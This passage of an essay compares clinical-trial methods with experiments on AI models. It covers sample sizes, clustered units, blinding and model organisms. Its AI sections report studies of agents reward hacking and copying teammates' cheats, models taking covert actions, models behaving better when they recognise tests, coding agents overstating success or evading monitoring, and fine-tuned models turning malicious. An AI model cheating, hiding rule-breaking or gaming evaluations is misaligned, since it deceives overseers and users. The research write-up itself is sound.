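The 16 comes from two conventions. With n patients in each group, chance makes the observed difference vary with a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in about 5% of trials of a treatment that does nothing. They also want an 80% chance of a significant result if the treatment works, which requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

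With death rates of 27% and 7%, p is 0.17 and d is 0.20:

n = 16 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.04 ≈ 56

The streptomycin trial happened to be almost exactly this size. Thorlund and Gluud (2026), in *The Historical Development of Sample Size Estimation*, note that the 1948 report mentions no sample size calculation and that practical considerations seem to have determined the number of patients.

Now suppose that a treatment lowers a death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Then p is 0.0075 and d is 0.005:

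n = 16 × 0.0075 × 0.9925 / 0.000025 ≈ 4,800

The treatment prevents half of all deaths, but a trial needs about 85 times as many patients to detect the effect because so few people die in either group. Louis had 41 patients in one group and 36 in the other, and he would have needed about 100 in each to reliably detect a gap as large as the one he reported.

The rule is approximate, and researchers who use it will miss one real effect in five. To miss only one in ten, they have to replace the 16 with 21. Researchers can therefore learn little from a small trial without a significant result. According to *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*, many medical authors in the 1970s still took such results as proof that two treatments were equally good.

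### Slow acceptance and evidence-based medicine

The medical profession adopted randomisation slowly. Hill continued to recommend alternation in his textbook until the 1955 edition. In the late 1970s, nearly a quarter of trials concerning pregnancy and newborn babies still used alternation or similar methods. The US Food and Drug Administration began to require randomised trials in 1970, according to Respectful Insolence's *What next for the randomized controlled clinical trial* (2016), and by the 1980s doctors were calling them the gold standard.

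Randomised trials took so long to arrive because doctors had to accept that their own judgement needed checking, and many did not want to. The technique was available much earlier. People have drawn lots for thousands of years, and in 1835 a group of doctors in Nuremberg tested a homeopathic remedy by shuffling numbered vials, with neither the participants nor the organisers knowing which ones contained it. Hill said late in life that he had left the word "randomization" out of his early book because it might scare doctors off. Matthews (2026), in the second part of the history, doubts this and thinks that Hill never fully grasped the theory. Both explanations may be partly true.

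AI developers can skip much of this history because the randomised trial already exists for them to use. They are less likely to avoid the reluctance to test a change that already seems to work.

In the early 1990s Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and others at McMaster University in Canada began to promote what they called evidence-based medicine. They taught doctors to search for published studies and judge their quality, and to rely less on personal experience, senior colleagues and reasoning from mechanisms. The movement made the evidence hierarchy famous. In 1993 researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that collects the trials of a treatment and reviews them together.

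### What philosophers object to

Advocates of evidence-based medicine rate a study highly only if it is properly randomised. *What good is randomization in Randomized Controlled Trials?*, a seminar outline from Oxford Talks, calls randomisation an odd virtue because it deliberately adds chance to an experiment.

The philosopher John Worrall argued in 2002 that randomisation does not guarantee balanced groups. Patients differ in many ways that might affect the outcome, so at least one factor will probably be badly unbalanced, even if each one is unlikely to be. With 100 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of serious imbalance, the chance that at least one is seriously unbalanced is over 99%. These imbalances would even out over an endless series of randomised trials, but doctors usually have only one or a few. Worrall thought that researchers could do as well by deliberately matching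 the groups on known factors.

The arithmetic is right, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, replies that researchers are interested in only one variable, the outcome. Hidden factors matter through their combined effect on it, and many of them have opposite effects. Their combined effect also makes patients within the same group fare differently, and statisticians use that variation to calculate the margin of error. The margin therefore already allows for chance imbalances between the groups. Chance may have put more of the sickest patients on bed rest in the streptomycin trial, but Armitage's figure shows how rarely it would create an imbalance large enough to produce the result.

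Matching allows no such calculation for factors nobody has thought of. Donald Mainland, a Canadian-based anatomist turned statistician whose work Matthews (2026) describes, recommended using both methods: group patients by the obvious factors, then randomise within the groups. Hill's separate envelopes for men and women did this for sex. Mainland criticised researchers who skipped randomisation because they could not see how bias might get in, comparing them to chemists who assume their glassware is clean because it doesn't look dirty.

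Senn (2013) nevertheless agrees with Worrall that randomised trials cannot supply all the evidence doctors need. Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, has argued this most forcefully. She accepts that a good trial can show that a treatment worked for the people in it. But to conclude that it will work for other people, she argues, a doctor needs further evidence that they also have whatever helped it work in the trial.

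Randomisation decides which group patients join after they enter a trial, not who enters, so it does not provide evidence that the results apply to other patients. Mainland warned that the patients at any one hospital are rarely a random sample of everyone with the same diagnosis. The streptomycin patients were all under 31, so the trial was weaker evidence about a patient of 70. Aspirin's benefit after a heart attack did not carry over to people without heart disease.

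I think this objection is more serious than Worrall's, because enrolling more patients of the same kind would not answer it. Doctors have to find out what the treatment needs in order to work. Crofton's team in Edinburgh eventually cured all their patients with tuberculosis of the lungs by combining drugs that had done well in trials. They also investigated why treatment failed in particular patients, and often found that a doctor had prescribed the wrong combination or that the patient had stopped taking the tablets. A hospital that bought the same drugs but did not follow up its patients could not expect the same results.

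## Controlled experiments on trained models

Suppose a developer wants to test a new way of training a model not to lie to users. The trial would need the same parts as the streptomycin trial. The treatment is the new training, and the comparison group is models trained the old way. The endpoint might be the share of test questions on which a model lies. Whoever marks the answers should not know which model gave them, and the model should not be able to tell the test from ordinary use.

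Some of this is easier to arrange with AI models than with patients. But researchers have to decide what counts as a patient, and they often can't keep a model from recognising a test.

### What counts as a patient

The organisers of the streptomycin trial assigned treatments to patients and then counted patients. AI researchers can choose between several units:

| Unit | How researchers assign the treatment | What they learn about |
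|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Each prompt comes with one of two instructions | How one trained model answers |
| Conversation | Each conversation or task gets one of two set-ups | How one trained model behaves over many steps |
| Training run | They train several models with the intervention and several without | Whether the training method works |
| Model family | They repeat the experiment on other developers' models | Whether it works for models in general |

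Running a prompt costs almost nothing, while training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so a typical experiment has thousands of prompts and very few training runs. But 1,000 answers from one model are more like 1,000 blood samples from one patient than like 1,000 patients. If that patient reacts unusually to a drug, all the samples will be misleading in the same way.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they randomise whole hospitals, because patients in the same hospital share its doctors and habits. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation, ρ. Here it is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between training runs. Take m answers from one model, each with variance σ², and let any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

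[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent answers the variance would be σ²/m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the **design effect**, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the number of independent observations they are worth. With 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.1:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 100.9 ≈ 10

A million prompts would also be worth about 10 independent observations, because that number can never exceed 1/ρ. If the researchers instead trained ten models and gave each 100 prompts, the resulting 1,000 answers would be worth about 92. To detect a fall in misbehaviour from 27% to 7%, which matches the difference in deaths in the streptomycin trial, they would need about 56 independent observations per group. This would take at least six training runs per group, even with 1,000 prompts for each run.

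The correlation of 0.1 is only an example. If models misbehave on 17% of prompts on average, a correlation of 0.1 implies that the misbehavior rate has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across repeated runs of the same training. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 4 points, and 1,000 prompts would be worth 91 observations. Researchers can only find out which correlation is closer to the truth by repeating the training, which they were hoping to avoid because it is expensive.

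The correction also depends on the question. If a developer only wants to know whether the model it is about to release lies less than the previous one, it can count every independently chosen prompt, because it isn't making a claim about any other model. But a claim that its training method reduces lying also covers models it hasn't trained yet.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, all copies of six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade such cheating, which is known as reward hacking. Among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. With so many agents, chance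 can't explain that difference in Luna. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Because those 84 cases all come from one model, they are close to a single observation of how AI models in general respond to a cheating teammate.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly arranged links and 26% in networks where linked agents had mostly the same neighbours. Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. More than 3,000 agents took part, but agents in the same network influenced each other, so the comparison was between 12 networks. Vaccine researchers sometimes randomise whole villages for the same reason.

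### Treating identical copies

In a crossover trial, each patient takes two treatments in turn, which is the nearest a doctor can get to comparing a patient with himself. The design works only for lasting conditions, and the first drug may still be acting when the patient starts the second.

AI researchers can copy a model's weights, treat one copy and leave the other alone. They can also restart a conversation from the same point with one sentence changed. Vaid showed agents the same cheat by the same teammate and varied its entry in the shared record. When the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When an additional line showed that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% did.

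Because the copies start out identical, researchers don't need to assign them to treatments at random, as medical trials do to spread sicker patients evenly between groups. But training still involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these chance choices. Two copies trained on the same data with different seeds can turn out differently, so a good trial repeats both treatments with several seeds.

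Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used copies of a model to test a simple alignment intervention. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code can become malicious in general, for example by expressing hostility towards humans. Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example, then removed it when they tested the model. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

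The experiment had several comparison groups, all starting from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Copies trained on the bad examples without the instruction became misaligned, while copies trained on similar but harmless examples did not. Copies trained on the bad examples with the instruction were far less misaligned, and they still learned to write insecure code.

The researchers also tested a placebo, an instruction of similar length and wording that mentioned writing code but not errors in the code. It didn't work, which is good evidence that the meaning of the instruction mattered and not just the extra text. They got similar results with two other sets of training examples and with two other models, which is stronger evidence than thousands of extra prompts to the first model would have been.

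In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. When the training examples had no added instruction, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish examples came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it reliably answered in French.

The treatment has side effects and limits. When the training answers were in both Spanish and capital letters, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn the capitals less well, though this didn't happen with the Qwen model. Some instructions could still bring out the malicious behaviour after inoculation, including one that told the model to write secure code. Tan and colleagues tested the method only with fine-tuning on examples, not with reinforcement learning. A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025),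 suggests choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, because stronger instructions leave less of that behaviour afterwards.

### One training run per treatment

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, but pre-training often takes too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether text about AI in the pre-training data affects how a model later behaves. It compared four models of 6.9 billion weights whose training data differed only in its text about AI. The data for two of the models included artificial documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that behaved badly or well.

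The endpoint was how often a model chose the misaligned one of two possible actions in a described situation. Tice and colleagues wrote the added documents to match some of these questions and held other questions back:

| Text about AI in the training data | Matching questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
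| Ordinary text plus stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The held-back questions matter because a model could do well on the others by learning the answers from the documents. The advantage also remained after post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

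But each row of the table describes one training run. A run would have taken a single H100, a specialised AI chip, about 20,000 hours, or more than two years. The error bars that Tice and colleagues report cover variation across eight ways of formatting the questions, but not across repeated training runs of the same model with different seeds.

How much this matters depends on ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the difference between two runs on the same data would have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the fall from 45% to 9% would be less than two standard deviations. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, and chance would be very unlikely to produce such a fall.

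Other runs make the smaller value more plausible, at least for this result. A model trained on good stories with most other AI text removed did about as well as the one in the table. Adding the good stories only during the last tenth of training also gave most of the benefit. The rise from 45% to 51% has no such support and may well have been chance. It disappeared on the held-back questions, and after post-training the model trained on bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

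### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% after it.

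AI researchers can avoid the weakness of before-and-after comparisons like Semmelweis's by keeping the untreated model and giving both versions the same tests on the same day. But o3's training had also changed how the model responded to tests, which complicated the comparison.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that some of the training at least doubled how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could find and edit remarks about being tested. Covert behaviour increased when they removed these remarks and decreased when they inserted ones from other transcripts. The model therefore seems to have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

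A made-up example shows how this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it mistakes a test for real use, and in 2% when it recognises the test. Training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else.

Before: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

After: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The measured rate falls by more than half, but in real use the model still misbehaves 10% of the time.

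Doubling a low rate of test recognition could not account for the whole improvement in o3. If the model had recognised 10% of tests before training and 20% after, and had behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate of covert actions would have fallen by only a ninth. The actual rate fell more than thirtyfold. Recognition could explain all of that only if the trained model recognised nearly every test and usually didn't mention it. The training probably did some good, but we can't tell from the test results how much of the improvement carries over to real use.

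### Evaluation awareness as failed blinding

A drug with noticeable side effects can undo the blinding in a trial. A patient with a dry mouth may guess that he got the real tablet, and may then report feeling better because he expects to. An alignment intervention has the same effect if it increases evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked each model to classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

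This shows what models can do when asked. They may not think about being tested unprompted, though some do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on the tests so often.

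Counting such remarks is also not enough, because a model's silence is weak evidence that it took a test for real use. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7. Yet in at least 93.9% of their answers to test questions, the models gave no sign of having noticed that they were being tested. The pattern may partly reflect subject matter, since the test prompts were questions designed to measure honesty and the ordinary ones came from real chats.

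Recognising a test is also different from acting on that recognition, which the essay *a framework for eval awareness* calls evaluation gaming. In experiments on several open models, inserting remarks about a test mostly had little effect on behaviour, so the size of the problem seems to vary between models. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may behave differently in tests because it has learned habits that happen to fit test questions, or because it pursues different aims when it detects a test. Its behaviour in the tests looks the same either way.

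The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. According to Hobbhahn, this has become a separate stage of the work, and it can backfire because models hold false beliefs. For example, a model that is wrong about today's date may find a correct date suspicious. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, deleting the last answer and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the original answers still influenced how test-like a conversation seemed, even after the last nine messages were replaced.

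Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic turned down some of the internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This fits the view that it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. But turning such features up or down can damage a model, so some of the extra misbehaviour could have come from the damage. Heidari and colleagues got only empty answers at some settings.

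OpenAI and Apollo tried to prevent a model from becoming aware that it was being tested by removing training examples in which it remarked on a test, but its awareness still rose during training. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy could make this awareness harder to see without making it rarer. Li and colleagues recommend that developers at least publish a measure of it next to each safety result, much as some medical researchers ask patients at the end of a trial which treatment they think they had.

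The surest way around the problem is to study real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2%. The study had no comparison group, but a developer could create one by randomly assigning sessions to the old or the new version of a model. By Lehr's rule, the developer would need about 2,400 sessions per group to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which a popular product could collect in a day. The developer could not ethically use this method for very dangerous behaviour, because real users would bear the risk.

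### League tables of finished products

Most published comparisons of models do not test an intervention. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

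An outside company runs the tracker, every model faces the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data. A business choosing a coding agent can learn something useful from the tracker.

A developer who wants to reduce cheating can learn much less. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The two models may differ in size, training data, post-training and much else, and any of these could explain the difference in cheating. Comparing them is like comparing two hospitals' death rates without knowing which treatments each hospital uses.

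The number of scenarios also limits precision. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Repeats measure a model's behavior in that scenario more precisely, but they don't add new kinds of task. With 25 scenarios, the gap between Astra and Sol is too small to mean much.

Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. The UK AI Security Institute has another AI model read each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor misses some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat, and a program can automatically detect when a model takes one. This is closer to counting deaths in a drug trial than to grading X-rays, which requires more judgment.

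Even when the record of what a model did is clear, people may disagree about how to interpret it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier version of Astra that a chess game would test "your ability", and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. Hoang then added a definition saying that the game tested the model's own thinking, and the model used the program in none of five attempts. If the definition had made no difference, a split this clean would have had about a 1 in 53,000 chance of occurring, so 25 games were enough to show an effect in this model. The earlier "cheating" may have been partly a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

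Model rankings can also change with the setting. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, whereas OpenAI's models often did. But Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking test scores against what happens after release and revising the tests accordingly, as regulators have done with medical devices.

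Gray Swan could also use its scenarios for real trials. A developer would have to submit several pairs of models, all trained from the same starting point, with a new seed for each pair. One model in each pair would be trained with a given intervention and the other without it. Gray Swan would test the models without knowing which ones had received the intervention.

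## Evidence from mechanisms, animals and model organisms

A controlled experiment can show that a treatment works without showing how. Doctors and AI researchers also use what they know about a body or a network to predict what a treatment will do. Before risking harm to patients or paying for a large training run, they often try the treatment on a stand-in, such as a rat with an injured brain or a small model trained to misbehave.

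### Reasoning from a mechanism

*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) describes mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences that links a treatment to an outcome patients care about. One of its examples is hormone replacement therapy. The body absorbs the oestrogen, which binds to receptors on cells. This lowers fats in the blood, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, so women who take it should have fewer heart attacks.

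Health records also seemed to support the treatment. One study compared 2,656 women who took hormones with 3,437 who did not, and found lower mortality among those who took them from every cause except cancer. Doctors prescribed the treatment widely until 2002, when a randomised trial suggested that it made heart disease, strokes and breast cancer more likely. The earlier studies had already given reason for doubt, because women who did not take hormones also died more often from homicide. Hormones could not explain that difference, so the groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers still think that the treatment protects women in their fifties, since many women in the trial were over 60.

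An argument from mechanism fails if any of its steps is wrong. If it has six independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 53%. Even if they are, the drug may have other effects in the body that nobody thought of. Howick mentions a chart of human metabolism with 49 notes, some of which mark steps as unknown, and a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. Drugs for irregular heartbeats also had a plausible mechanism, but they turned out to kill patients.

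Evidence-based medicine gives mechanisms little weight. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine put them at the bottom of its 2011 ranking of evidence. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) reproduces a teaching pyramid from a New York medical school that places animal and test-tube research below opinions.

Howick thinks this goes too far. He would accept reasoning from mechanisms if researchers know every important link between treatment and outcome, know how each one behaves under treatment, and allow for chance in all of them. His example is a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a wider windpipe lets more air through, so radiotherapy should help these patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did. But this chain is unusually short, and doctors already knew from clinical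 studies that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so they needed the mechanism only for the last step, from a smaller goitre to easier breathing.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that mechanisms deserve a much larger role. To establish that A causes B, they hold, researchers normally have to establish two things. One is that A and B go together even among people who are alike in every confounder C:

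P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C)

The other is that some mechanism links A to B and can account for this correlation.

A correlation can have many explanations besides causation, and knowledge of mechanisms helps to rule them out. A large study found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users of mobile phones, and a Swedish study had similar results. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) nevertheless declined to call phones a cause of cancer, partly because the evidence for any mechanism was weak. Studies of patients also remained limited for aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, but the agency concluded that it causes cancer once researchers had worked out how it does so.

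Doctors used aspirin against pain long before anyone could explain how it worked, so it looks like a counterexample. Howick adds general anaesthesia, whose mechanism researchers still don't understand well.

Williamson replies that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. If enough large, well-run trials rule out chance, bias and confounding, then some mechanism must connect the tablet with the relief. This seems circular to Howick, because a trial that shows a difference would then also show a mechanism, and requiring evidence of a mechanism would add nothing.

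Howick's argument is stronger where good trials exist. Williamson concedes that trials can be enough on their own, though he thinks this is very rare. The thesis is more useful where trials are weak or their results are absurd. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer for 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The praying was done in 2000, and the patients prayed for had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson thinks the lack of any mechanism by which prayer could change the past outweighs the trial. Howick would reject the result on statistical grounds, since deaths did not differ significantly and the other differences were tiny. Those objections are fair, but few readers would have looked for such flaws if the treatment had been an antibiotic.

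Ignoring mechanisms can also lead to deaths. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply their blood with oxygen, but a machine can oxygenate the blood outside the body. Early studies without randomisation suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood exactly why it should. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson agrees with John Worrall, the critic of randomisation, that these trials were unnecessary.

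### From animals to patients

A drug that works in rats will work in people only if the relevant mechanisms are similar enough. IARC found that limonene, a substance in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats, but the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not extend the finding to humans. It classified benzo[a]pyrene, a component of smoke, as a human carcinogen without any study that had measured people's exposure to it, because the mechanism in humans closely matched the one in animals.

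For most treatments, researchers know much less about how well animals match humans, and they have to test the treatments in people to find out. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues followed 281 treatments for at least ten years after the first animal experiment. Half of them reached a study in humans, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% won approval, which is about one in eight of those that reached a randomised trial. The true rates could be lower, because the treatments came from reviews of how well animal results carry over to humans, and such reviews may favour fields with some successes.

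Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. For each treatment, they compared the share of positive human studies with the share of positive animal studies as a ratio, then pooled the ratios. A treatment that did better in people than in animals can offset one that did worse, so the pooled figure can be high even if animal studies predict human results poorly. It does not mean that human studies confirmed 86% of the animal findings. Of the animal studies, 79% were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

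Results for sudden injuries, such as burns and damage to the brain or spinal cord, are worse. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) traced 1,257 studies in rodents and other small animals, 20% of which led to human trials. Of 83 drugs that reached human trials, only three won approval as new treatments for the injury in question. The other 80 were not necessarily useless, since 29 won approval for a different condition and many were still experimental. But progesterone, which did well in dozens of rodent studies of brain injury, failed in two trials with more than 2,000 patients in total.

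Animal studies can fail to predict results in patients partly because the animals, or the way they are treated, differ from the patients. Researchers test stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and patients after about 19 minutes. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, has a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry, so no rodent study could have detected it.

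Other causes lie in the experiments themselves, and researchers could remove them without using a different species. Entwistle and colleagues found an adequate method of randomisation in only 18% of the studies. In 34%, the assessors clearly did not know which animals had received the treatment. Laboratories are also more likely to publish favourable results than unfavourable ones. These problems can make a drug appear to work in animals when it doesn't, and it may then fail in patients.

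### Models with a known fault

AI researchers' counterpart to the laboratory animal is the **model organism of misalignment**, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. *Scheming AIs* (2023) credits the idea to Hubinger and colleagues, who proposed starting with artificial cases, in which researchers more or less give the model its fault, and then moving towards realistic ones. The advantage is that researchers know what is wrong with the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment arises by itself, researchers often don't know the ground truth and can't easily control for confounding.

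The best-known examples are models that become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in GPT-4o in 2025 and called it **emergent misalignment**. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then built a series of such models.

Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each request, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on one type of answer, with three random seeds each, then asked them 44 unrelated questions. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong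 answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In health, a training set with one wrong answer in four was enough to cause mild misalignment.

The condition was also easy to treat. Further training on 120 examples of secure code lowered one model's misalignment score to 0.1%.

### Finding the mechanism and blocking it

To find out why bad advice about cars would make a model suggest robbing banks, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into separate features. They had 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity.

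They first compared the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. A feature might rise without having anything to do with the misbehaviour, so they tested each one by steering. If h is the model's activity at some layer and d is the direction of a feature, steering replaces h with

h + αd

where α sets the strength. With a positive α they tried to make the healthy model misbehave, and with a negative α they tried to cure the misaligned one. They kept α low enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

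The strongest of their final ten features, which they named the "toxic persona", is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. They suggest that a model learns many such characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits. The feature also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the model still passed every behavioural test.

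Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, turned this kind of finding into a treatment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to give bad financial advice, and used similar steering tests to find 20 features that controlled the resulting misalignment. Then they started again from the healthy model and added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

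Here z is the activity of a harmful feature in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in an untouched copy, and the sum runs over the selected features. If a feature rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If it falls to 1, there is no penalty. (For features that the bad training had weakened, the penalty applies to decreases instead.)

The penalty's strength, λ, works like a dose. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test questions. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21% with almost no side effects. At 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. The researchers largely removed this side effect by keeping the layers after the penalised one fixed during training.

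They also used the 20 features from the financial model when training on six kinds of bad data, including wrong legal advice and insecure code. Averaged over all six, a medium dose cut misalignment by 93%, raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the training task by about 4%. Performance here means giving the bad advice the model was trained to give, so they had the difficult task of preserving a fault in one subject while stopping it from spreading to others.

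This is better evidence than most medical arguments from mechanism, because it includes a controlled comparison. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activity had changed, worked partly or not at all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that their method worked better than either inoculation prompting or preventative steering, a method from *Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) that steers the model's activity during training to keep an unwanted trait from developing. They repeated the main experiment with three seeds and with two other small models.

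But when they trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even at high doses of the treatment. It disappeared when they replaced the activity at the penalised layer with that of the healthy model, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, apparently in features they had not penalised. Penalising newly found features as well kept misalignment lower. In Howick's terms, their knowledge of the mechanism was incomplete, and they noticed only because they treated and measured for longer.

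### Implanted faults and natural ones

A stroke that a researcher causes in a young rat differs from one that follows decades of high blood pressure. Likewise, a fault implanted in a model with a few thousand examples may differ from one that develops in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had only a short period of fine-tuning to examine.

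Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that implanting a behaviour can itself damage a model. They examined 80 published model organisms, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their creators had trained them to answer only yes or no. The models' general conversation had deteriorated, and another AI model could usually tell their written reasoning from that of the original model. When asked to explain its decision, one model gave no reasons. Implanting the same rules by training on pairs of better and worse answers avoided much of the damage.

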